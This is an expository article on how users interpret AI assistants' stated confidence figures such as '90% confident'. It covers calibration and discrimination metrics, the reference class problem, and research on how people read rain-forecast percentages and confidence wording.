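# How users interpret numeric confidence statements from AI assistants

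## What "90% confident" can mean and how it is checked

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can attach a number to an answer, as in "I am 90% confident." This number, the assistant's *stated confidence*, can appear in the reply or in a label below it, and is meant to help people decide which answers to rely on and which to check. Psychologists study how the public interprets percentages in general, researchers in human-computer interaction test confidence labels on users, and machine-learning researchers measure whether the numbers match how often the answers are correct.

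A user might ask an assistant for the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller and get a number of milligrams followed by "90% confident". It is unclear what the 90% is a percentage of.

On a *single-answer reading*, the figure is the chance that this particular dose is correct, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it is wrong. Checking an answer is worthwhile when the effort is less than a tenth of the harm a wrong answer would do. That is nearly always the case for a drug dose, which the user can check against the leaflet, but usually not for a pub-quiz answer given with the same 90% confidence.

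On a *track-record reading*, the figure is the share of past or similar answers that were correct. A user who hears it this way still has to decide whether the painkiller question resembles the questions in the record. Someone who suspects that dose questions are harder than those the assistant usually answers will adjust the 90% downward before acting on it.

On an *effort or conviction reading*, the figure shows how much the assistant checked, or how firmly it holds the answer. It doesn't imply that one in ten such answers will be wrong. A high number means the user can skip checking, even when the question is about a drug, while a low number is a reason to tell the assistant to look again. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so that she wouldn't need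 to. Another used the figure to judge "how much research I should put in myself", which is compatible with any of the three readings. Researchers may find the readings hard to tell apart, because two people can both check less at 90% but understand the number differently. Some of the eight had another reading, in which the percentage was the portion of the reply that was accurate.

### Ninety per cent of which answers?

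Whether the painkiller dose turns out to be right or wrong, that one answer can't show whether 90% was the right figure, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. Researchers therefore define *calibration* over sets of answers. A model is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct, about 60% of those at 60%, and so on. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls this a population-level property and distinguishes it from accuracy. A model that puts 70% on every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right.

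A calibration test directly addresses the track-record reading. Evidence for the single-answer reading has to come indirectly from the same results. Those results don't support the effort reading, because a model could be right nine times in ten without checking anything. Testing that reading would require looking at what the assistant did, such as whether it ran a search.

Now give the assistant a record. The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched.

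| Questions answered at "90% confident" | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Drug doses | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The figure is exactly right for the 1,000 statements taken together, but it misleads the person with the painkiller question, who expects one dose in ten to be wrong when three in ten are. It is also too low for the general answers, of which only one in twenty is wrong. A percentage refers to some set of cases, its *reference class*, and "90% confident" doesn't specify which. A "30% chance of rain" also leaves the class unstated, and people make different assumptions about what it is.

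Telling the user the accuracy for the drug-dose row would be better than telling them 90%, but the painkiller question belongs to other rows too. Suppose 100 of the dose questions concerned adults, with 85 answered correctly, and 100 concerned children, with 55 answered correctly. The figure for an adult asking for themselves would then be 85%. But if the record were sorted by subject, 93% of all answers about painkillers, including side effects and brand names, might be correct. Neither "doses for adults" nor "painkillers" contains the other, and the record may hold only six past answers about adult doses of painkillers, or none. Each class suggests a different probability for the same answer, and the record alone doesn't determine which to use. This is the *reference class problem*, which the logician John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later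 named.

The assistant's accuracy over all its answers, at every level of confidence, is a separate figure. If it also gave 1,000 answers at 60% and got 600 right, it is correct 75% of the time overall. The 75% score and the "90% confident" shown on the screen are both correct, but they measure different quantities. A high overall score also does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence figures. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated.

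### What checking more groups can settle

How much the drug-dose row should bother a user depends on what else the user knows. The 2024 blog post *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty by giving predictions that are indistinguishable* states that someone who chooses an action purely on the basis of a calibrated prediction can't do better than treat it as the true probability. This guarantee applies only when the person uses no other information, and the person with the painkiller question also knows that they asked about a dose.

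Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within groups, which would require 90% to hold for answers about doses as well as for all answers together, cannot give a score a single meaning. The paper is about fairness in risk scores for people, but its argument applies fairly easily to answers. In its example, an algorithm gives Emily, a white woman aged 20, a score of 8, which should signal an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with an 8, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. Yet the share is 67.5% among women with an 8 and 70% among white women aged 20 with an 8. Calibration by race and age doesn't settle which of these figures is Emily's probability unless one has already decided that race or age is the right class for her.

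Adding more groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because any predictor that makes mistakes is miscalibrated on the group made up of those mistakes. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. In the assistant's record, that group would be the 100 wrong answers, all given at 90% confidence. This example is somewhat artificial because nobody can identify the group beforehand, but the drug-dose row and Emily's case don't have that limitation.

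Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that the problem has no general solution for one individual, but they deny that it accumulates when a model makes thousands of predictions. The worry at scale is that two models could both match the observed frequencies in every group anyone has thought to check, yet give very different probabilities for many of the same cases, leaving no clear grounds for preferring one model to the other.

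Roth and Tolbert treat the cases where two models disagree as a new group to check. Say two models rate the same 200 dose answers, and the first gives every answer a much higher figure than the second, averaging 90% against 60%. Because the averages are 30 points apart, at least one model must be off by 15 points or more, whatever the true share of correct answers. If 140 of the 200 are correct, the first is off by 20 points and the second by 10. Correcting a model on a group where it is off lowers its average squared error (the squared difference between its figure and the outcome, counting 1 for correct and 0 for wrong). That error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the two models nearly agree on almost every case. For models whose squared error starts at 0.1 or less, Roth and Tolbert estimate that reaching agreement to within 5 points on 95% of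 cases takes only about 800 rounds and 34,000 examples.

The underlying technique is *multicalibration*, which makes a model's average prediction match the record within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. It can work for any specified list of groups, though the rarer the rarest group is, the more data it needs. A developer could use it to lower the assistant's figure to about 70% on doses and raise it to about 95% on general questions, which would serve users much better. But the person with one painkiller question still couldn't tell which of the remaining rows is theirs, and the technique can't correct for a group that nobody has recorded. Hu grants that multicalibration may make individual predictions more likely to be correct and denies only that it fixes what a score means, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Roth and Tolbert have a good answer for whoever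 runs the assistant and has to stand behind thousands of figures, but it is less help to a user who has only one.

### Where the figure comes from

So far the 90% has simply appeared on the screen. In practice it can come from at least three places, and they needn't agree.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these along an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

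$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives tiny values for long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. Both describe the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that the answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question, and a model has to divide its probability among all such versions. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each option has one letter. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the probabilities of A,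 B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. When a company doesn't release token probabilities, researchers can estimate confidence by sampling several answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one.

Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability that the model assigns to "(A)" is called P(True). This number also comes from inside the model, but it concerns whether the answer is correct, however it is worded. Numbers that researchers read from a model's probabilities in either way are called *model confidence*, and ordinary users seldom see them.

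Users mostly see a confidence number that the model generates as text, like the rest of its reply. In an early example, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) uses a prompt that gives the model arithmetic problems with answers and confidence percentages to imitate. One of them rounds 57,368 to the nearest hundred, gives 57,400, and adds "Confidence: 19%". The answer is correct, but that doesn't show the 19% was a mistake, just as one wrong painkiller dose stated with 90% confidence wouldn't show the 90% was a mistake.

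The way researchers request the number varies, and the variation matters here more than it might seem to. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that asks how confident the model is, on a scale from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". Nothing in that wording requires that answers at 90 be correct nine times in ten; taken literally, it is a scale of conviction. The prompt that Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took over from Tian and colleagues asks for the probability that the guess is correct, which is the single-answer reading. So the ambiguity is there before any user has seen the figure. (Whether written figures match accuracy is a separate question, and no prompt settles it by its wording.)

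Even a confidence figure taken directly from token probabilities depends on how it is measured. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models to four sets of questions fixed, so accuracy did not change, and varied only the text that preceded each answer. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Compared with accuracy, the score was mostly too low after the bare question, and it was too high after the original prompt for every combination of model and question set. An interface that displayed "73%" or "15%" without explaining how the figure was measured would have given its users very little information.

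### Scoring a whole record

Calibration as defined above is all or nothing, and real models are always somewhat off. The usual measure of how far off is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$, compare the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

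$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, an assistant might give ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. If seven of the first ten are correct, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.20. If six of the second ten are correct, there is no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, which means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by an average of ten percentage points.

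The absolute value bars in the formula remove the direction of the error, so 0.10 could equally come from an underconfident model. The result also depends on how the bins are set and how the gaps are combined. Steyvers and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps. Comparing ECEs across papers is therefore risky.

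There is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the figure to choose between answers. Tian and colleagues note that a system which guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. It is also useless for telling good answers from bad ones. That ability is *discrimination*, and researchers measure it by the *area under the curve*, AUC or AUROC (the curve in question is the receiver operating characteristic, which the definition below doesn't need). Pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence:

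$$\text{AUC} = \frac{H + \tfrac{1}{2}E}{R \times W}$$

Here $R$ is the number of right answers and $W$ the number of wrong ones, so there are $R \times W$ ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. $H$ counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence figure, and $E$ counts the ties. Ties are common because assistants often give round numbers, and the standard practice is to count each tie as half. A value of 0.5 means the figures separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

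The twenty answers include 13 correct and 7 incorrect ones, which make 91 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher figure in 28 pairs and ties in 45, so the AUC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance. Changing every 90% to 70% and leaving the 60% answers alone reduces the ECE to zero, because seven of the ten answers given at 90% were correct. The AUC stays at 0.55 because it depends only on the order of the figures, which hasn't changed. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but its figures are still little help in deciding which answers to check.

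The reference class problem also affects ECE. All 1,000 answers in the earlier record fall in a single bin at 90%, and 90% of them are correct, so the ECE is zero. Computed separately, it is 0.05 for the general questions and 0.20 for the drug doses. The errors cancel when the two groups are pooled, so an assistant could have a perfect score even though its dose answers were wrong three times as often as its stated confidence implied.

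Both measures need only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, so researchers can also apply them to *perceived confidence*, the user's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, and compare the result with the model's. Developers could publish their models' scores with little extra work, since most benchmarks already supply the marks, but they mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, although the older GPT-4 report had included some. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. Still, a user who reads "90% confident" as a claim about the model's track record will usually have no published record to look up.

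## How people read percentages from forecasters and other people

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2002, of how 750 people in five cities interpreted a forecaster's percentage. American newspapers and broadcasters have given chances of rain since 1965, so New Yorkers had lived with such forecasts the longest, followed by people in Amsterdam (since 1975) and Berlin (since the late 1980s). In Milan only websites carried them, and in Athens the mass media didn't report them.

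Each person imagined a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and picked the best and the worst of three explanations: that it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Gigerenzer and colleagues counted "days" as correct because meteorologists score their forecasts that way. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days" as the best explanation, compared with a fifth to a third of people in the European cities. The most popular choice there was "time", and people most often called "days" the worst. One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd." People who had spent more of their lives with percentage forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose "days" (a correlation of 0.2), and New York was the only city whose result fitted the idea that a longer history of such forecasts brings better understanding.

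The survey also asked people to explain the forecast in their own words. Many restated it as "a 3 in 10 chance", and some said they felt they knew what it meant but couldn't explain it. Others gave interpretations that weren't on the survey's list. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists believed it would rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black, and some people in Amsterdam thought the percentage measured how much rain would fall. The Dutch confusion is partly understandable, because the national weather institute gave two different interpretations on its website. It explained that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain (a conviction reading), then gave a table in which 10–30% meant rain "almost nowhere" (a region reading).

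Someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the day is sure that it will rain, so they should take an umbrella at a much lower percentage than someone who thinks it may not rain at all. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for people who had chosen "days", 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". The order makes sense, but the differences are small. Either people don't act on the meaning they pick from a list, or the list doesn't capture what they believe. Both are reasons not to infer how people act on a percentage from what they say it means.

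### Do people misread the probability or the event?

An earlier study, *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), reached a more optimistic conclusion. In 1979, the researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students. They wanted to separate two mistakes that critics of percentage forecasts had treated as one: misunderstanding the event (where and when rain is forecast) and misunderstanding the probability (how likely 30% is).

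When asked what event the forecast described, only 39% gave the official answer, which is rain at a particular point in the forecast area, such as one's own house. Another 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. People understood the probability much better, with 65% answering one question correctly and 90% another. Most errors on the harder question came from people who thought rain would fall on *exactly* two of ten such occasions, rather than approximately two. Murphy and colleagues also tested a forecast without a number, "precipitation is likely today", and even fewer people (28%) identified the event correctly, so dropping the percentage would not have removed the confusion.

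Gigerenzer and colleagues agree with Murphy and colleagues that people mostly understand the probability itself. Very few respondents in Gigerenzer's study confused 30% with, say, odds of 3 to 10. But Murphy and colleagues think forecasts lack a clear definition of the event, while Gigerenzer and colleagues think they lack a reference class.

This disagreement matters for an AI's "90% confident" because it resembles the difference between a single-answer reading and a track-record reading. Two of the 1980 team had earlier defined a 30% forecast as one where the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for sure or ten dollars if it rains tomorrow. That definition concerns only tomorrow, whereas "days like tomorrow" refers to a record. The 1980 questionnaire's question about the event had no "days" option, and the 2002 survey had no option that simply meant "tomorrow, rain is 30%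 likely". A New Yorker who thought that would probably have picked "days" as the closest option. Open answers suggest that such people are common. Of the 76 people in Eugene who explained the forecast in their own words, 44 restated it as a chance of rain that day, and 18 described a share of similar days. The rain surveys are therefore good evidence that many people choose the wrong class when they have to choose one, but poor evidence of how many would have thought of a class at all.

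Misunderstanding the probability and misunderstanding the event are also harder to separate than the 1980 study suggested. Someone who takes "a 30% chance of rain" to mean that it will rain in 30% of the region understands what 30% is but applies it to the wrong thing, and so sees no uncertainty about whether it will rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients starting Prozac, an antidepressant, that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. Many became anxious. He then switched to saying that of every ten patients he prescribed it to, three to five had such problems, which seemed to put people more at ease. He realized he had never checked how patients understood the original figure. Many had thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, when he meant that 30–50% of patients would develop a problem.

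That is one doctor's anecdote, but Gigerenzer and Galesic (2012), in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, later tested the phrase on 190 people in Berlin. Among those aged 18 to 35, 65% of the less numerate and 78% of the more numerate understood it as a share of patients. Among those aged 60 to 77, the figures were 33% and 38%, and a third took it as a share of sexual encounters. Some people in every group thought it meant that sex would be 30–50% less enjoyable. Gigerenzer and Galesic conclude that skill with numbers made almost no difference. The 13-point gap among the younger people may be more than that, but it is much smaller than the gap between the age groups.

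### How stable the survey answers are

Later surveys haven't shown much improvement. *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23% took a 30% chance of rain to mean that it rains on 30% of days with that forecast, while 47% thought it would rain in 30% of the area. Of 144 German weather service staff who worked on meteorological matters, 21% also chose the area.

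About half the US population knows what a 20% chance of rain means, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), which describes research by the psychologist Susan Joslyn. The science journalist Sharon Begley reports that Joslyn's team asked 450 college students how much of the day it would rain and over what area, and 43% correctly answered that they couldn't tell from the forecast. The share rose to 52% when the forecast also gave the 80% chance of no rain, or showed the chance as a pie chart.

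These figures depend heavily on how the researcher words the options. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) points to a 2008 American study in which people answered two slightly different multiple-choice questions about the same kind of forecast. On one, 29% chose the "days" answer, on the other 19%, and only 7% chose it both times. If people had a settled understanding of the percentage, far more of those who got one question right should have got the other right as well. The paper's explanation is that "days like tomorrow" is hard to picture, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the answer is wrong. When the correct answer referred instead to a share of the simulations that forecasters run for the next day, more people picked it. This makes the public look less confused, but it also means that a survey can partly create the reading it reports. (The paper adds that earlier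 attempts to explain the reference class to people had brought slight improvements at best.)

### "90% sure" and "a 90% chance"

Rain forecasts usually give a "chance", while AI assistants typically say they are "confident". Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that such words signal to listeners what kind of uncertainty the speaker has in mind. On their account, "I am 90% sure" expresses *epistemic* uncertainty, where the fact is knowable but the speaker may lack some knowledge. "I think there is a 90% chance" expresses *aleatory* uncertainty, where the outcome is partly random and the speaker is thinking of how often such things happen.

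Two years of the *New York Times* contained 965 relevant statements: 361 with confidence words ("sure", "confident" or "certain") and 604 with likelihood words ("chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability"). Writers and the people they quoted used likelihood words for 71% of future events but only 45% of past ones. They also used them in 94% of statements when a prediction rested on calculation or logic, compared with 51% when it rested on intuition or no stated source. Numbers appeared more often with likelihood words (24%) than with confidence words (11%), so "90% confident" is a less common phrase than "a 90% chance".

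In one study, 154 students chose whether "___% sure" or "___% chance" sounded more natural for events such as earning a certain grade average or the existence of intelligent life on other planets, then filled in the percentage. Their choices split almost evenly. They chose "sure" more often for events that seemed more knowable to them, but only by about three percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability. The average percentage was 74.7% for those who chose "sure" and 53.2% for those who chose "chance". In a smaller study of 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives used "sure" more often, but only for events about themselves.

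One of the studies directly tested how listeners interpret the wording, which is the important question for an AI's users. It showed 128 students pairs of speakers who gave the same number in different words. For example, Colin is 70% sure that he'll win a poker tournament, and Shane thinks there is a 70% chance that he will. The students had to decide which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Most matched Colin with his own skill and Shane with the field. In the main analysis, 105 students made the predicted match on an average of 7.78 out of 10 such items, compared with the 5 expected from guessing. This is a strong result, but the students saw both wordings side by side, which encourages people to look for a difference, whereas a user who reads only "90% confident" has nothing to compare it with.

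Two further experiments avoided that problem by giving people one wording at a time. In one, 374 online participants completed sentences such as "I am 60% sure that..." or "I think there is a 60% chance that...", and they completed the "sure" versions with events that they later rated as more knowable. In the other, 299 students judged whether a friend, Tom, had been wearing a cap the day before. They knew how often Tom wore one, and they had either an impression or only a vague sense of having seen it. Students who filled in "I am ___% sure" gave more weight to the memory, while those who filled in "there is a ___% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. The wording changed which evidence students used but hardly changed their average percentages. These students were producing percentages, and people who receive them might not be affected in the same way.

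### "I am certain" and "it is certain"

Another line of research holds that listeners notice the grammatical subject of a confidence statement. In 2016, Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen published five studies in "There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain". People predicting the winner of a sports event gave a higher percentage for the same event when the sentence began with "I am" than when it began with "it is". They also regarded the impersonal version as more objective and reliable, and the personal one as more revealing of the speaker's own view. Løhre and Teigen suggested that the pronoun might matter more than the choice between "certain" and "probability".

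Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, objected that nobody had varied the subject of such sentences ("I" or "it") independently of the uncertainty word ("certain" or "probability"). They did this by asking 192 people to rate eight sentences that all put rain tomorrow at 80%. Changing "I" to "it" or "there is" moved the ratings about one point on a four-point scale from the speaker's opinion towards objective fact. Changing "certain" or "sure" to "probability" or "chance" had no such effect. Participants also rated whether the speaker was thinking "most of the current signs point to rain tomorrow" or was thinking of how often it rains after signs like these. Changing the uncertainty word affected this rating, but changing the subject did not.

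Fox and Ülkümen take this as proof that the two features of the sentence do separate jobs, and statistically it is. But the second effect was 0.13 of a point on a four-point scale, with a p-value of 0.037. That scale comes closer than any other in this literature to asking whether people hear a single-answer or a track-record claim, and the choice of words barely moved it. (Fox and Ülkümen had devised the scale for this study and say that the idea is hard to get across to participants, so the true effect may be larger.)

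A set of experiments from 2017 varied only the pronoun. Juanchich (2024) summarizes them as showing that people trust "it is very uncertain" more than "I am very uncertain", except when an expert is talking. In one experiment, 256 French speakers read football predictions from an ordinary member of the public. They thought the "it is" versions were more informative and more often based on statistics, though they took both versions to express the same probability. The exception for experts rests on an experiment with 81 students, who found a football expert more knowledgeable when saying "I am" and a novice more knowledgeable when saying "it is". Averaged over both kinds of speaker, the pronoun made no difference. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (Løhre and Teigen, 2020), 259 people read about leaders choosing between options, such as innovation projects, and again responded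 better to "it is uncertain" than to "I am uncertain".

Even a claim of complete certainty can backfire. Across nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared statements that included the word "certain" with plain ones. In one of their scenarios, Alfred says in a pub that a town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says that he is certain another town is 50 miles away. Most people thought Alfred was the more confident. In two of the studies the researchers used the same four scenarios but swapped the pronouns, which allows a direct comparison:

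| Claim | Share favoring "I am certain" over the plain claim | Share favoring "It is certain" over the plain claim |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two towns | 42% | 43% |
| Result of a past chess game | 43% | 50% |
| Political scientist's election forecast | 42% | 70% |
| Climate scientist's sea-level forecast | 42% | about two-thirds |

In every row, "I am certain" did worse than saying nothing about certainty. Teigen and Juanchich suggest that people don't normally vouch for the obvious, so vouching for a claim hints that it is open to dispute or comes from judgment rather than measurement. "Certain" also made estimates vaguer. Most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600.

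The last two rows fit badly with the exception for experts. The election and sea-level forecasts came from scientists, yet "I am" did worst compared with "it is" in those two cases. The wordings differ, since the football expert was "almost certain" or "very uncertain" and the scientists were simply certain. But the two studies behind the table had about 300 people each, and the football experiment had 81, so it would be unwise to rely on the rule that experts should speak in the first person.

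### Confident advisers, right and wrong

Teigen and Juanchich still accept the *confidence heuristic*, the idea that people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence. They describe the evidence for it as consistent, with a replication as recent as 2024. They also cite a 2020 study in which verbal expressions of uncertainty about an estimate lowered trust in the number but not in the person or organization that gave it.

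How much a confidence statement helps seems to depend on who makes it. In then-unpublished work, Ülkümen and colleagues asked people where they would send an essay. Most preferred a literary journal whose editor was "80% sure" of publishing it to one whose editor thought there was "an 80% chance". The preference was much weaker when the journals' mail clerks made the statements. An editor, unlike most clerks, can know things about the decision that a record of past submissions wouldn't show.

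People rate a wrong estimate as more nearly right when the adviser admitted doubt. Teigen and Juanchich told some participants that the towns in the pub scenario were really 40 or 60 miles apart, so that both men were off by ten miles, and asked how right each had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Alfred's plain estimate scored 2.26, while Bruno, who in this version had said he was not certain, scored 5.28. Part of that gap may come from Bruno's wording, since "I am not certain that the distance... is 50 miles" is true if the distance is 60. In the next study he said that he thought it was 50 but wasn't certain, and he still scored 4.47 to Alfred's 2.67. In both studies, a wrong "I am certain" scored almost the same as a wrong plain statement.

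In another unpublished study by Ülkümen and colleagues, participants thought an executive who was "70% sure" sales would rise was more likely to be promoted if they did, and more likely to be fired if they didn't, than one who saw "a 70% chance". Both gave the same number, so a wrong forecast should have counted equally against them. People apparently think that someone who says "sure" is staking something personal on the outcome. But these experiments concern a single forecast or estimate, so they don't show whether people would discount the same adviser's next "70% sure".

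### Replacing the person with an AI

The problem of the missing reference class carries over most directly to AI assistants, because it comes from the percentage itself, whoever states it. Some of the eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took the figure as the portion of the reply that was accurate. This closely matches the "region" reading of rain forecasts, with errors spread over a text instead of rain over an area. A person with this reading is sure that a tenth of a "90% confident" reply is wrong and may look for the wrong part. The reading makes little sense for a reply that consists of one number, such as a drug dose, so it should be more common with long answers.

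The share of people who chose a given reading of a rain forecast can't be used to predict how many AI users hold any particular reading, because it ranged from a fifth to two-thirds for the same question in different cities and changed again when researchers reworded the options. The weak correlation between exposure to forecasts and understanding them may be more useful as a warning. People find out the next day whether it rained, yet years of this taught them very little about what the percentage meant. Someone who asks an assistant a question often never learns whether the answer was right, and has no obvious set of similar questions to relate the percentage to.

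The wording research was about human speakers, and Ülkümen and colleagues deliberately excluded statements by machines or prediction algorithms from their newspaper study. If their findings did apply to an AI, "I am 90% confident" would sound like a claim about the AI's own knowledge. In their example, "I am 90% sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara" may express how firmly the speaker believes it, which is close to a conviction reading. A 90% chance of having answered that question correctly may instead refer to how often the speaker's similar answers turn out correct, which is a track-record claim. A developer who wants users to hear the track-record meaning shouldn't expect much from replacing "confident" with "chance", because the effect in the rain sentences was so small. Saying what the 90% is a percentage of would at least remove the ambiguity from the text.

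Findings that depend on what listeners believe about the speaker are the least safe to apply to AI assistants. Users may see the same assistant as an expert on grammar and a novice on their own medical history, and even for people, the evidence on how experts should phrase their doubts is mixed. Experiments that give an AI first-person wording are a better guide. Career consequences are even harder to carry over to AI. An executive who says "70% sure" risks a job, which gives listeners some reason to think the figure was chosen carefully. An assistant that writes "90% confident" faces no such risk, so users who read the phrase as they would a colleague's may assume it was chosen under the same pressure to be careful.

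## What AI users say a confidence figure means

Some chatbot users' explanations of what a confidence percentage means resemble the misreadings of rain forecasts. Others make sense only for an assistant that cites sources and can look things up. Warren and colleagues heard both kinds in March 2025, when they interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools every day or every week. In hour-long remote interviews, the participants looked at mock-ups of a phone conversation in which someone asks a chatbot about a medication's side effects. The chatbot's first reply carried a high-confidence indicator and its second a low one. One version showed the confidence levels as 85% and 30%. Other versions used the words "high" and "low", or put the confidence into the reply itself ("reliable sources agree" for high, "I can't confirm this information" for low).

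The interviewees gave four readings of the figure:

- the chance that the response is correct, which is the single-answer reading
- the share of the response that is accurate
- the share of the response that comes from the source it cites, or in one 17-year-old's words, that it is "100% accurate to what the source said"
- a sign that the AI has already "double-checked" the answer, which is an effort reading

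Warren and colleagues mention a fifth meaning, agreement among sources, when they discuss their results, but not in their account of what the interviewees said. The idea may come partly from the mock-up that included the words "reliable sources agree".

The list doesn't include reading the percentage as a track record. One woman trusted sources that had "provided accuracy for years", but there is no sign that she or anyone else applied this idea to the chatbot's percentage. If that is typical, users aren't thinking about how often the chatbot is right when it gives a particular figure, which is the one thing a calibration test measures directly.

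### What each reading leaves to check

Suppose the chatbot's reply lists ten side effects and has "85% confident" below it.

| Reading | What 85% would mean | What the user still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the response is correct | There is a 15% chance of a mistake somewhere in the list | The whole list, if a mistake would matter |
| Share of the response that is accurate | One or two of the ten side effects are wrong | Every item, because nothing marks the wrong ones |
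| Share that comes from the cited source | One or two of the ten aren't in the source | Those items, and whether the source is right |
| Sign that the AI has double-checked | The AI has verified the list | Little or nothing |

The first two readings sound alike but imply very different numbers of mistakes. If a ten-item list has an 85% chance of being entirely correct, and mistakes in different items are unrelated, each item has about a 98.4% chance of being correct, and the user should expect an average of 0.16 mistakes per list. A user who thinks 85% of the items are correct should expect 1.5 mistakes, more than nine times as many.

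At 30% the readings differ even more. Under the first reading, the list probably contains a mistake, but perhaps only one. Under the second, seven of the ten side effects are wrong and the list is nearly worthless. Under the third, the AI wrote most of the list without support from its source, though the list might still be right. A user with the fourth reading would probably ask the AI to look again.

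Warren and colleagues warn that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" is likely to check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely correct". This is plausible, but they inferred it from the interviews. Their experiment with 5,151 people measured impressions of a chatbot and didn't ask anyone to decide whether to check an answer. The woman who took confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked its answer was talking about an AI that says it is "very confident", so it isn't clear how she would interpret the remaining 15% in "85% confident".

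Under the source reading, a false answer can get a figure of 100% if the source contains the same mistake. The 17-year-old who gave this reading also said he would want the figure to be 100% for a question about a drug. If the figure meant faithfulness to the source, an assistant could honestly say 100% whenever it copied the leaflet accurately, but it could rarely do so if the figure meant the chance of being correct. The teenager added that if a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong, he would be "very mad" and would probably give up using AI. But if 85% is the chance of being correct, about one in seven answers given that figure should be wrong. Someone who would quit after the first mistake seems to be treating the figure as a guarantee, though people don't always do what they say they would in an interview.

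### Where the readings may come from

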